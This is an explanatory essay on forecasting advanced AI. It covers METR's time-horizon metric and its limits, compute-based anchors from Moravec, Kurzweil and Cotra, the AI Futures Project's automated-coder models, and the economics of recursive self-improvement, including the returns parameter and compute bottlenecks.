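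Nobody knows whether difficulty for AI will keep rising at the same rate with human completion time for tasks that take people weeks. A model that assumes a straight line couldn't show another range where difficulty levels off. Outside software, human time and AI success may hardly be related. Nguyen and Fithian cite work that found little connection between them in video understanding, and another study that found the same across a broad range of paid work.

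### What happens at the top of the suite

To measure an AI's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the AI usually completes and some that it usually fails. By early 2026 it was running short of tasks that were hard enough. Its 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to about 8 or 20 hours. METR lowered the estimate to 12 hours the next month, after correcting a mistake in its curve fitting.

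With so few hard tasks, the result also depends on details that should hardly matter, such as occasional failures on easy tasks. When Barry altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though this was better than its real performance. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a few failures on easy tasks make the whole curve slope more gently. Removing those failures made it steeper, and it reached 50% success at a shorter task length.

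Barry also tried leaving out the tasks that METR had published, about 15% of the suite. Most AIs' horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to about seven hours. Opus 4.6 may have seen the published tasks in training, though Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on them. The drop came almost entirely from five optimisation problems, a type of task that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at, so METR suspects it mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

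For similar reasons, Cotra (2026), who had joined METR before writing *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. By May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing task suite.

Adding longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. The tasks that METR added in November 2026 have much longer estimated times, which raises the ceiling but makes the top of the scale depend more on estimates and less on timed attempts.

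### Tasks that need judgment

Even a sound measurement of performance on METR's tasks might be a poor guide to performance on other work. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the 2025 paper, lists several reasons for caution in a January post for METR (2026). Time horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and using a computer. Most jobs also have unclear goals and require knowledge of what colleagues have already tried, whereas METR's tasks are self-contained.

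A gap in level doesn't necessarily mean slower progress. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields. If horizons in two fields both double every 131 days, a field that is 40 to 100 times behind will reach today's software level in about two to two and a half years. It matters whether AI is improving at the harder kinds of work at the same rate but with a delay, or more slowly.

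METR's November update included work that a computer can't grade. In one task, AIs designed new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. In another task, AIs graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

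METR rated the latest AIs, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, an improvement on a year earlier, when it had rated AIs "clearly below the bar". The scale is too coarse to give a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on tasks like these will remain hard to establish.

Choosing a research direction is this kind of task, so the gap is especially relevant to forecasts of self-improving AI. Training an AI to choose well is also harder, because a company can't automatically reward a choice whose value takes months to become clear.

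### Naam's comparison with real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the charts are badly misleading about ordinary research work. He compares them with new figures from OpenAI and Google on how well AI performs tasks inside those companies. OpenAI published its figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026).

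Naam used 80% horizons. He estimated the newest AIs' benchmark horizons from their ECI scores because METR's suite couldn't measure them. The table gives the ratio of each benchmark or forecast horizon to the horizon on real work.

| Compared with real work | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon estimated from the ECI, same AI | 33 times | 41 times |
| Horizon estimated from the ECI, best AI on 1 September 2026 | 133 times | 177 times |
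| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times | 114 times |

The best AI's estimated horizon was 26.7 hours. Dividing that by Naam's ratios gives horizons on real work of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either the METR trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

OpenAI's other results sound much better. In September, its earlier report *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help.

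These claims are compatible with a 12-minute horizon because they use different standards. The claim that the research intern can do some tasks that take days doesn't give a success rate. An agent that completes 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, over ten times its 80% horizon. METR's results for Opus 4.6 had a similar spread, with a horizon of 12 hours at 50% success and a little over an hour at 80%. Success also varied greatly with the kind of work, so a single horizon leaves out most of what a manager would want to know. OpenAI's agents scored 79% on checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models.

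### Replies to Naam

In an addendum, Naam discusses three objections from his critics. One is that the ECI may be the wrong comparison. This is a fair objection to the 26.7-hour figure, an estimate made by extending the relationship between two metrics beyond the range where METR trusted its own results. Part of the gap could come from that conversion rather than from a difference between benchmarks and real work.

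Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could explain part of the gap with the best AI available, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare results for the same AIs. Naam had little Anthropic data, and he criticises the company for making METR redact the most compelling evidence from its report on Anthropic's progress.

The third objection, that some workplace tasks are impossible, matters because an 80% horizon is very sensitive to such tasks. Suppose an AI has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes on tasks that are all possible. If 15% of the tasks people give it can't be done, perhaps because the instructions leave out something essential, it must succeed on 94% of the possible tasks to succeed on 80% of all of them. Its 80% horizon then falls to about five minutes, while its 50% horizon falls only to about 80 minutes.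 METR avoids this problem by checking its tasks and removing broken ones.

The two sets of figures may also measure human time differently. METR times people who are new to a project, who need longer than the people who work on it every day. If OpenAI's times are for researchers who already know the code, a one-hour task in OpenAI's figures might count as several hours on METR's scale.

These points could shrink the gap considerably but probably can't remove it. The 2025 paper found that AI did much worse on messier tasks, and METR later found that AI scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests graded it. OpenAI itself reported that its models did worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite.

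Naam's evidence about growth may matter more than his ratios. If real-work horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 18 months, which would matter to a forecast for 2027 but much less to one for 2035. If they are growing much more slowly, the gap will keep widening, and the benchmark trend will be little help in predicting when AI will do the work. Four months of data from one company isn't enough to tell which is happening, especially since METR's own doubling times are unreliable over periods that short.

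### How much of the trend to extend

The slope is the most reliable part of METR's trend for forecasting, provided it comes from several years of data. Kwa likewise writes in his post for METR that the rate of growth mattered more than any single AI's horizon. Estimates of the doubling time for AIs released since 2023 or 2024 range from about three to five and a half months, depending on the tasks and the starting date. If doubling times stayed in that range for another year, horizons would grow between 4.6- and 17-fold. Even the slope therefore leaves a good deal of uncertainty about horizons at the end of 2027.

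The level of AI time horizons is much less certain than the trend. For AIs whose horizons fall near the middle of the task suite's range, the estimate is uncertain by about a factor of two in each direction. If horizons double every four months, this shifts the date when AI reaches a given horizon by about four months each way. For AIs near the top of the range, the error can be several times larger.

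The least settled question is what a horizon means for real work, and more data of the same kind won't answer it. None of the tasks in METR's January suite involved working with a person over several exchanges. Kwa points out that an AI with a three-year horizon might be able to complete a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager, or might be able to do the whole job alone. The metric doesn't distinguish between these cases, so anyone who uses a horizon as the threshold for automating research has to decide which they mean.

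## From a trend to an arrival date

To turn a trend into an arrival date, a forecaster needs a **threshold premise**, the assumption that when a metric reaches some value X, AI will have some capability Y.

Past values of the metric can't establish this premise, because none of them come from an AI that had capability Y. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, compared forecasting advanced AI to heating water. The water looks much the same at 150°F as at 70°F, but someone with a thermometer can predict that it will boil at 212°F. They can predict this because people have boiled water before and noted the temperature, but nobody has measured the metric on an AI that could replace a company's programmers.

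### Counting doublings

Suppose the best AI has a time horizon of 40 hours, a working week. If horizons grow exponentially, the wait until they reach a threshold is:

wait = doubling time × log₂(threshold / present horizon)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings. A work-year is about 2,000 hours, or 50 working weeks, so going from a week to a year takes 5.6 doublings. The table shows the wait at METR's November 2026 doubling time of 3.6 months and at its original doubling time of seven months.

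| Threshold | Doublings needed | Wait at 3.6 months each | Wait at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 2.1 | 7 months | 14 months |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 20 months | 40 months |
| Ten work-years (20,000 hours) | 9.0 | 32 months | 63 months |

Uncertainty about the slope and uncertainty about the threshold make each other worse. Raising the threshold from one work-year to ten delays the projected arrival by about 12 months if horizons double every 3.6 months, but by about 23 months if they double every seven months.

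Suppose a forecaster is 80% confident that the threshold is between one and ten work-years, and 80% confident that the doubling time is between 3.6 and 7 months. If the two errors are independent, the median wait is about 36 months, with an 80% range of roughly 24 to 54 months. This range is narrower than the 20 to 63 months in the table because the forecaster is unlikely to make two large errors that both lengthen or both shorten the wait. Learning the exact threshold would narrow the range only a little, to about 26 to 50 months.

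On an exponential trend, even a tenfold error in the threshold therefore shifts the predicted date by only about 3.3 doubling times. But if the metric leaves out something that the capability requires, the formula will give a fairly precise date for when the metric reaches the threshold, not for when the capability arrives.

### Computing power equal to a brain

Early forecasters used the human brain to set the threshold. Hans Moravec, a roboticist working on computer vision in the early 1970s, found his computer far too slow and concluded that human-level AI needed much more computing power. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, disagreed. McCarthy thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins.

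To estimate how much power was needed, Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain*, started with the retina, because engineers had written programs that did a similar job:

1. The retina detects about a million edges and movements in each image and processes about ten images a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second.
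3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 100 trillion instructions a second.

Moravec checked this against Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It had about a thirtieth of the computing power he estimated for a human brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply only about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would make the two equal. This is weak support, because Moravec had no separate estimate of how efficiently Kasparov's brain played chess.

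In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build a powerful enough computer in about ten years. By the mid-1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to match the brain by 2020 or 2030, and in the 1990s he changed this to a $1,000 computer by about 2030. He focused on cheap machines because he doubted anyone would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of real people were available. AI companies now spend far more than that on a single system, partly because they can run many copies of it after training.

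By the early 2000s, several supercomputers had passed Moravec's 1980s estimate of the brain's computing power, 10 trillion operations a second. None of them produced human-level AI. His hardware forecast had been good, but nobody yet knew how to write the software for human-level AI.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) counted connections between neurons instead. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gave 20,000 trillion calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach this in about 2023. He pointed out that being wrong by orders of magnitude would shift the date by relatively few years. At the yearly doubling he saw in the 1990s, the 200-fold difference between his estimate and Moravec's would shift it by less than eight years.

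Kurzweil accepted that enough hardware would not automatically produce human-level ability. He thought the most compelling way to get the software was to scan a human brain and copy its design, and he expected microscopic robots to be able to do the scanning by 2030. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes his later prediction that computers would have the hardware and software to pass for human in conversation by the end of the 2020s. That date may turn out to be about right even if much of his reasoning was wrong. Engineers built today's AI by training neural networks, without scanning and copying a brain.

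### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the computing power needed to run a mind. *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train one. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wanted to forecast **transformative AI**, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Cotra first asked how many floating-point operations (FLOP) it would take to train such an AI with the methods of 2020. The brain shows that general intelligence is possible, but it isn't obvious what counts as "training" a brain. She therefore used six estimates, or **biological anchors**, and gave each a weight. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* gives these figures:

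| Anchor | What it is based on | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a network that computes as fast as a brain, with feedback after 1 to 1,000 seconds of experience | 10^32 | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
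| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Genome | A network as fast as a brain, with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that all six were far too low. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode worm.

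"Horizon" here means roughly how much experience a system needs before anyone can tell whether a change made it better or worse, which is different from METR's time horizon. An AI learning to predict the next word gets feedback at once, but one learning to run a company might wait years. Cotra considered the horizon the largest source of uncertainty in her report.

She then asked when a developer could afford the training. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the required computation every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years before levelling off. She also assumed that spending on one training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP.

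The model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and a 78% chance by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the model overestimated the probability for the next few years, when other obstacles might intervene, and underestimated it for the distant future, when researchers would probably have found other methods.

### Yudkowsky's objection

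Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argued that this whole approach was mistaken. He thought the date of AGI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they would need at each level of knowledge, but forecasters had a good graph of only the first.

He illustrated this with a joke, "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if everyone knew the law was exactly true, they couldn't work out when the world would end, because nobody knows the current minimum.

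Yudkowsky also denied that the brain gives useful information about the threshold. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy in completely different ways. He thought they probably use computation just as differently, and that people accept the comparison for computation only because they know less about how either one thinks.

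The comparison with energy goes too far. Moravec gave examples of vision and speech programs that improved as researchers got faster computers, and neural networks have since improved in a fairly regular way with more computation. Nobody has found that AI gets more intelligent when it uses more electricity for the same calculations. But this evidence shows only that more computation helps, not that matching a brain's computation is enough.

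Yudkowsky thought AGI would probably arrive earlier than forecasts like Cotra's predicted, because knowledge usually accumulates and researchers look for methods that need less compute. He expected that if AGI arrived in 2040, its builders would use a method that nobody knew in 2021. He also noted that Cotra's median was 30 years away, which matches Platt's law, an old joke that forecasts usually put strong AI 30 years in the future.

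### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky answered that the report did not assume AI developers would use the methods of 2020, and that its estimate was more like a soft upper bound. By the time someone can afford to build transformative AI by brute force, someone will probably have built it that way or found a cheaper way. Read this way, the threshold premise assumes much less, because the forecaster only has to estimate how much computation would be enough, not how much the first transformative AI will use.

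But a bound of this kind holds only if the brute-force method works. Yudkowsky suspected that it would not, and that a scaled-up GPT-3 would stop improving at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to existing designs would be a strong contender, given enough computation and decades of further invention. This was their main disagreement about the evidence. Karnofsky has been closer to right so far, since developers have gone well past GPT-4 with neural networks trained on far more computation, although they also added new training methods.

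Karnofsky was also unimpressed by Platt's law. His own median estimate for transformative AI was 40 years away, and he knew people who used the same analysis and expected it within 15. He thought Moravec's forecast had been impressive for 1988, when most people dismissed the possibility entirely. However, if people can get anything from 15 to 40 years by putting different inputs into one model, the date depends less on the model than its detail suggests.

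A review posted below *Draft report on AI timelines* defended this flexibility. The reviewer compared Cotra's framework to a climate model and said everyone should start from it and change the parts they disagree with. Someone who thinks AI is short of data, for example, could add a trend for data. That makes the framework a good way to find out why two forecasters disagree, though not whose inputs are right.

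### The input that mattered

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026) finds that the report's strange anchors hardly affected its forecast, because the very high and very low ones roughly cancelled out. Keeping only the anchor based on a brain with a horizon of hours to days would have given nearly the same forecast. Cotra's estimates of spending and chip prices were also fairly close.

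The largest error was in the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, while later estimates put the gain at about 200%. She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She then assumed a slower rate because she expected progress on transformative AI to be harder. She warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

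Because of this and some smaller errors, Cotra projected that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. As a rough illustration, going from the 10^23 FLOP used for GPT-3 to 10^35 would take about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. Moving the threshold up or down by a factor of ten would change the wait by less than two years at either rate. Her error in the slope therefore changed the forecast more than a tenfold error in the threshold would have.

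Yudkowsky had calculated that Cotra's assumed rate of algorithmic progress implied that a researcher using 2006 techniques could match any AI of 2021 with about 50 times as much computation. He found this absurd, since those techniques could barely train a network with several layers. He took it as a reason to abandon the method, but it could equally have been a reason to assume a faster rate.

John Crox put newer estimates into a later version of Tom Davidson's model, which then gave a date of 2030 for AGI. Astral Codex Ten treats this as a sign that the method was sound and one input was wrong. That is plausible, but the new date has only been compared with other people's forecasts, and the threshold will remain untested until transformative AI arrives.

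### From time horizons to an automated coder

The AI Futures Project tried to improve on the brain by using a benchmark. Its AI Futures Model forecasts, among other things, when an **automated coder** will arrive. This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The original version of December 2025 worked roughly like this:

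1. A forecaster guesses what time horizon an automated coder would have.
2. The model extends the relationship between time horizons and effective compute to estimate how much effective compute such an AI would need.
3. It simulates the growth of effective compute. Growth may slow if companies run short of chips, money or energy, and may speed up as AI helps with research.
4. The automated coder arrives when effective compute reaches the required amount. Repeating the simulation with different inputs gives a range of dates.

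Forecasting with effective compute is better than extending a trend line over calendar time. If companies suddenly can't buy enough chips, for example, the forecast date becomes later, whereas METR's line would not change. But the forecaster still has to guess the threshold in step 1.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called the weaknesses of this method "huge". They didn't know what time horizon an automated coder would have, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough. Even a year-long horizon on METR's self-contained tasks might not carry over to a real job. But a company can split a year-long project into tasks that take a week each, so a much shorter horizon might be enough.

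Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling of the time horizon will be easier than the last. If AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of every length, its horizon has to become infinite, which an exponential never does. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after that takes 10% less time. The horizon then grows from 40 hours to ten work-years in 22 months, instead of the 32 it would take with a constant doubling time, and becomes infinite after 36. Raising the threshold above ten work-years would therefore delay the forecast by at most 14 months, whereas the delay would have no limit if the doubling time were constant.

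### Coding uplift and revenue

In August 2026 the forecasters added two other ways to set the threshold. The one they prefer uses **coding uplift**, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies work. An uplift of 1 means AI doesn't help, so they extrapolate the amount above 1.

A simple model with only three inputs illustrates the idea. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates for them were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the amount above 1, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The amount above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the automated coder arrives in May 2028.

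Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter most:

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Arrival date |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| An automated coder needs an uplift of 32, not 20 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time is 3.6 months, not 5 | November 2027 |
| Present uplift is 1.2, not 2 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift is 4, not 2 | September 2027 |

The full AI Futures Model has a median threshold of 32, and using that instead of 20 delays the predicted arrival of the automated coder by less than four months. Lifland and colleagues consider the threshold much less uncertain for uplift than for time horizons. They also expect uplift to grow somewhat faster than exponentially, but think this affects the result much less.

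Starting from the present value of uplift lets forecasters avoid a threshold they couldn't estimate, but that value is difficult to measure. A METR study found that AI made people 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees gave an average estimate of 4 in an April 2026 survey. Using 4 instead of 1.2 moves the arrival date by about 20 months.

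The forecasters have a better argument about the growth rate. Anthropic's employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but if they always exaggerate by the same proportion, the doubling time is still correct. Their answers rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the amount above 1 doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to about three and a half months because one of Anthropic's AIs was unusually far above the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to researchers who thought growth was slower.

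A high uplift also isn't quite the same as an automated coder. If AI did 95% of the engineers' work instantly and they did the rest at their old speed, they would finish 20 times as fast, but the company might still be unable to release any software without them. The threshold premise is still an assumption here, though it is more believable than for time horizons because uplift measures the effect on the engineers' own work.

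The other new method uses AI companies' revenue, which is easier to measure than time horizons or uplift. The group had tried a very simple version in 2025, when AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year and their revenue was growing about fourfold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion a year, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. But the group admitted it was unclear what level of revenue would indicate AGI. Revenue also depends on prices and on how quickly customers adopt AI, so it could rise or fall without any change in what AI can do.

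All three methods gave similar dates for an automated coder, which Eli Lifland and colleagues found surprising and somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs for each method without knowing what dates the other methods gave. Each forecaster then weighted the methods and adjusted the result. In August, assuming that companies went as fast as they could, their medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. They disagreed much more about how late an automated coder could arrive. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that it would arrive by April 2030, while Lifland gave a 90% chance that it would arrive by October 2070.

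## When AI that improves AI would accelerate progress

An automated coder would matter partly because it could help build its own successor. I. J. Good argued that once machines could do this well enough, their intelligence would soon far exceed ours. His argument needs one more premise, about how quickly research gets harder.

### Good's argument

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. His argument goes roughly like this:

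1. An ultraintelligent machine is better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
4. People designed the ultraintelligent machine, so it can design a machine better than itself.
5. That machine can design a still better one, and so on.
6. Therefore there will be an intelligence explosion.

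Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, though Ord notes that Good left the repetition in step 5 implicit. Step 1 is stronger than it needs to be, since a machine that beat people only at AI research could start the same process. Step 5 is less secure because, as *What Improves, Who Drives It* points out, a successor that is better at most tasks isn't necessarily better at producing further improvements.

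Even if step 5 is true, step 6 doesn't follow. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% more capable, which designs one that is 5% more capable, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine is better than the last, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Progress would also slow if each machine were 10% more capable than the last but took twice as long to design as the one before it. So an explosion requires that returns to research don't shrink too fast.

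Yudkowsky quotes a premise from the philosopher David Chalmers that would partly fill this gap. Chalmers's "proportionality thesis" is that when a system becomes more intelligent, the systems it can design become more intelligent by an equal amount. This rules out the shrinking gains in the example, but it doesn't settle how long each generation takes.

Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, to show why both the rate of multiplication and the delay between steps matter. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction sustained itself. It doubled only every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons emerged after a delay. With the same multiplication and no delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

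### The returns parameter

The **returns parameter**, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles:

software efficiency ∝ (cumulative research effort)^r

This has the same form as Wright's law, with research in place of production. Now suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips never changes.

1. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort per year doubles.
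2. Each doubling of cumulative effort takes twice as much work as the one before.
3. But software is now 2^r times as efficient as it was during the previous doubling, so the work gets done 2^r times as fast.
4. Each doubling of cumulative effort therefore takes 2/2^r times as long as the last.

If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and progress accelerates. If r is 1, progress continues at a constant exponential rate. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. The table uses an invented figure of four months for the first doubling of software efficiency. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient.

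| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 11 months | 3,900 years | 6,000 years |
| 0.8 | 4.8 months | 19 months | 8.2 years |
| 1 | 4 months | 4 months | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 3.6 months | 6 weeks | 2.1 years |
| 3.6 | 2.4 months | About a day | 10 months |

Economists often write the same model with two numbers:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is software efficiency, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. In this notation, r = λ/β. Ord shows what happens when AI supplies the labour. L becomes the number of chips multiplied by A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises as A rises only if λ is greater than β, which is the same as r being above 1. (Ord uses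 the letter r for 1 + λ − β, which also has its threshold at 1 but is otherwise a different number.)

Automation can greatly speed up progress even if r is below 1. Software efficiency has recently tripled about once a year, or doubled every 7.6 months. Suppose full automation suddenly shortens the doubling time to one month, and r is 0.8. Progress then slows with each doubling, but it takes nearly three years to return to the old pace. By then software is about 3,300 times as efficient, a gain that would have taken over seven years at the old pace. Even a temporary speedup of this size could change the world a great deal.

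Ord adds that the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. AI systems doing research could also make their successors smarter, so he treats the model as something of a lower bound.

### Estimates of r

Nobody has observed fully automated AI research, so researchers estimate r from human research by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For example, *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) cites OpenAI's finding that the computation needed to run an image recognition system of a given quality halved about every 15 months between 2012 and 2017. If research effort in that field had doubled every 20 months, r would be about 1.3.

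Eth and Davidson looked at several fields of AI and computer science and used the number of researchers as a measure of effort. They concluded that software was probably improving faster than effort was growing, which implies an r above 1. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, give two ranges:

- Epoch AI estimated between 0.8 and 3.5 doublings of efficiency per doubling of research input, depending on the field.
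- Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, after allowing for gains other than efficiency and making various other adjustments.

Davidson and colleagues gave about a 50% chance that the software loop would accelerate by itself. That seems reasonable given that the ranges run from a boost that soon fades to one in which the tenth doubling takes about a day.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put r at 1, exactly on the threshold. They assumed that software efficiency and research effort had both tripled each year. They also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would raise r to about 2.1 if effort still tripled.

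All these estimates use data from a period when companies were hiring researchers and buying chips at the same time. If the chips caused much of the progress, dividing that progress by the growth in researchers alone makes r too high for a world where only AI labour grows.

### Ideas get harder to find

The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that research effort had risen while research productivity had fallen across a range of industries, products and firms. Cunningham and colleagues cite this work as evidence that steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research. Good was therefore wrong to say that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines, because designing might get harder faster than the machines get better at it.

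But it doesn't show that an explosion is impossible, since r already includes the falling productivity of research. As *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out, progress can accelerate even as each improvement takes more work, if the amount of work people or machines can do grows fast enough. In semiconductors, for example, Davidson and colleagues estimate that each doubling of hardware research inputs has led to about five doublings of computing power per dollar. Although chips became harder to improve, they improved enough to be consistent with an r well above 1.

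But returns might shrink faster for AI researchers than for humans. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. People working on the same problem had needed an estimated $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain. The agents found their first improvements cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. This was one task, and the agents' results came from a single run. But if the pattern is general, running many more copies of the same AI would help much less than hiring more people did, and estimates of r based on human researchers would be too high.

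### Experiments need computing power

Automating AI researchers' work doesn't provide more chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs.

How much this matters depends on whether labour can replace compute. At one extreme, every idea needs a fixed amount of compute to test, and a million extra AI researchers would have to wait for compute. At the other extreme, the extra researchers could design experiments so well that they would need far fewer. As a middle case, suppose doubling labour alone produces half as much progress as doubling labour and chips together. An r of 1.6 for both would then fall to 0.8 for labour alone, so progress would slow down.

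Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two versions of a standard economic model and got conflicting results. In the later paper with Cunningham, they call these findings inconclusive and say nobody knows whether companies need more compute for experiments as their training runs get larger.

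Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computation that experiments need. If a new method trains an equally good model with half the computation, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of that quality. This reply works if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed quality, but not if they have to test each idea in a training run that uses a large share of the company's chips, because better algorithms don't let the company do more runs of that size.

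Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 is for cognitive work alone, so it partly accounts for scarce compute. But the shortage would get worse as AI labour grew, so r could start above 1 and later fall below it.

### Algorithms that need larger models

Some algorithms help only when developers have a lot of computing power to use with them. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the algorithms used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, have improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. They illustrate the problem with an extreme formula:

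capability = min(A, T) × T

Here T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect. If progress works like this, an explosion in software would stop until companies could buy more chips.

Cunningham and colleagues reply that developers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to have more compute each year. With a fixed supply of chips, developers would have looked for other improvements, as university researchers already do. This is plausible, but it makes the historical record a worse guide, because AI researchers would have to look for a different kind of improvement from those in the data.

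### Training takes time

Eth and Davidson also consider how long each new system takes to train, which Davidson and colleagues put at about three months for a leading model. If software efficiency doubles every few weeks, a three-month wait is a serious delay. Companies could respond by using some of the efficiency gains to shorten training, or by making improvements after the main training run, which take much less time.

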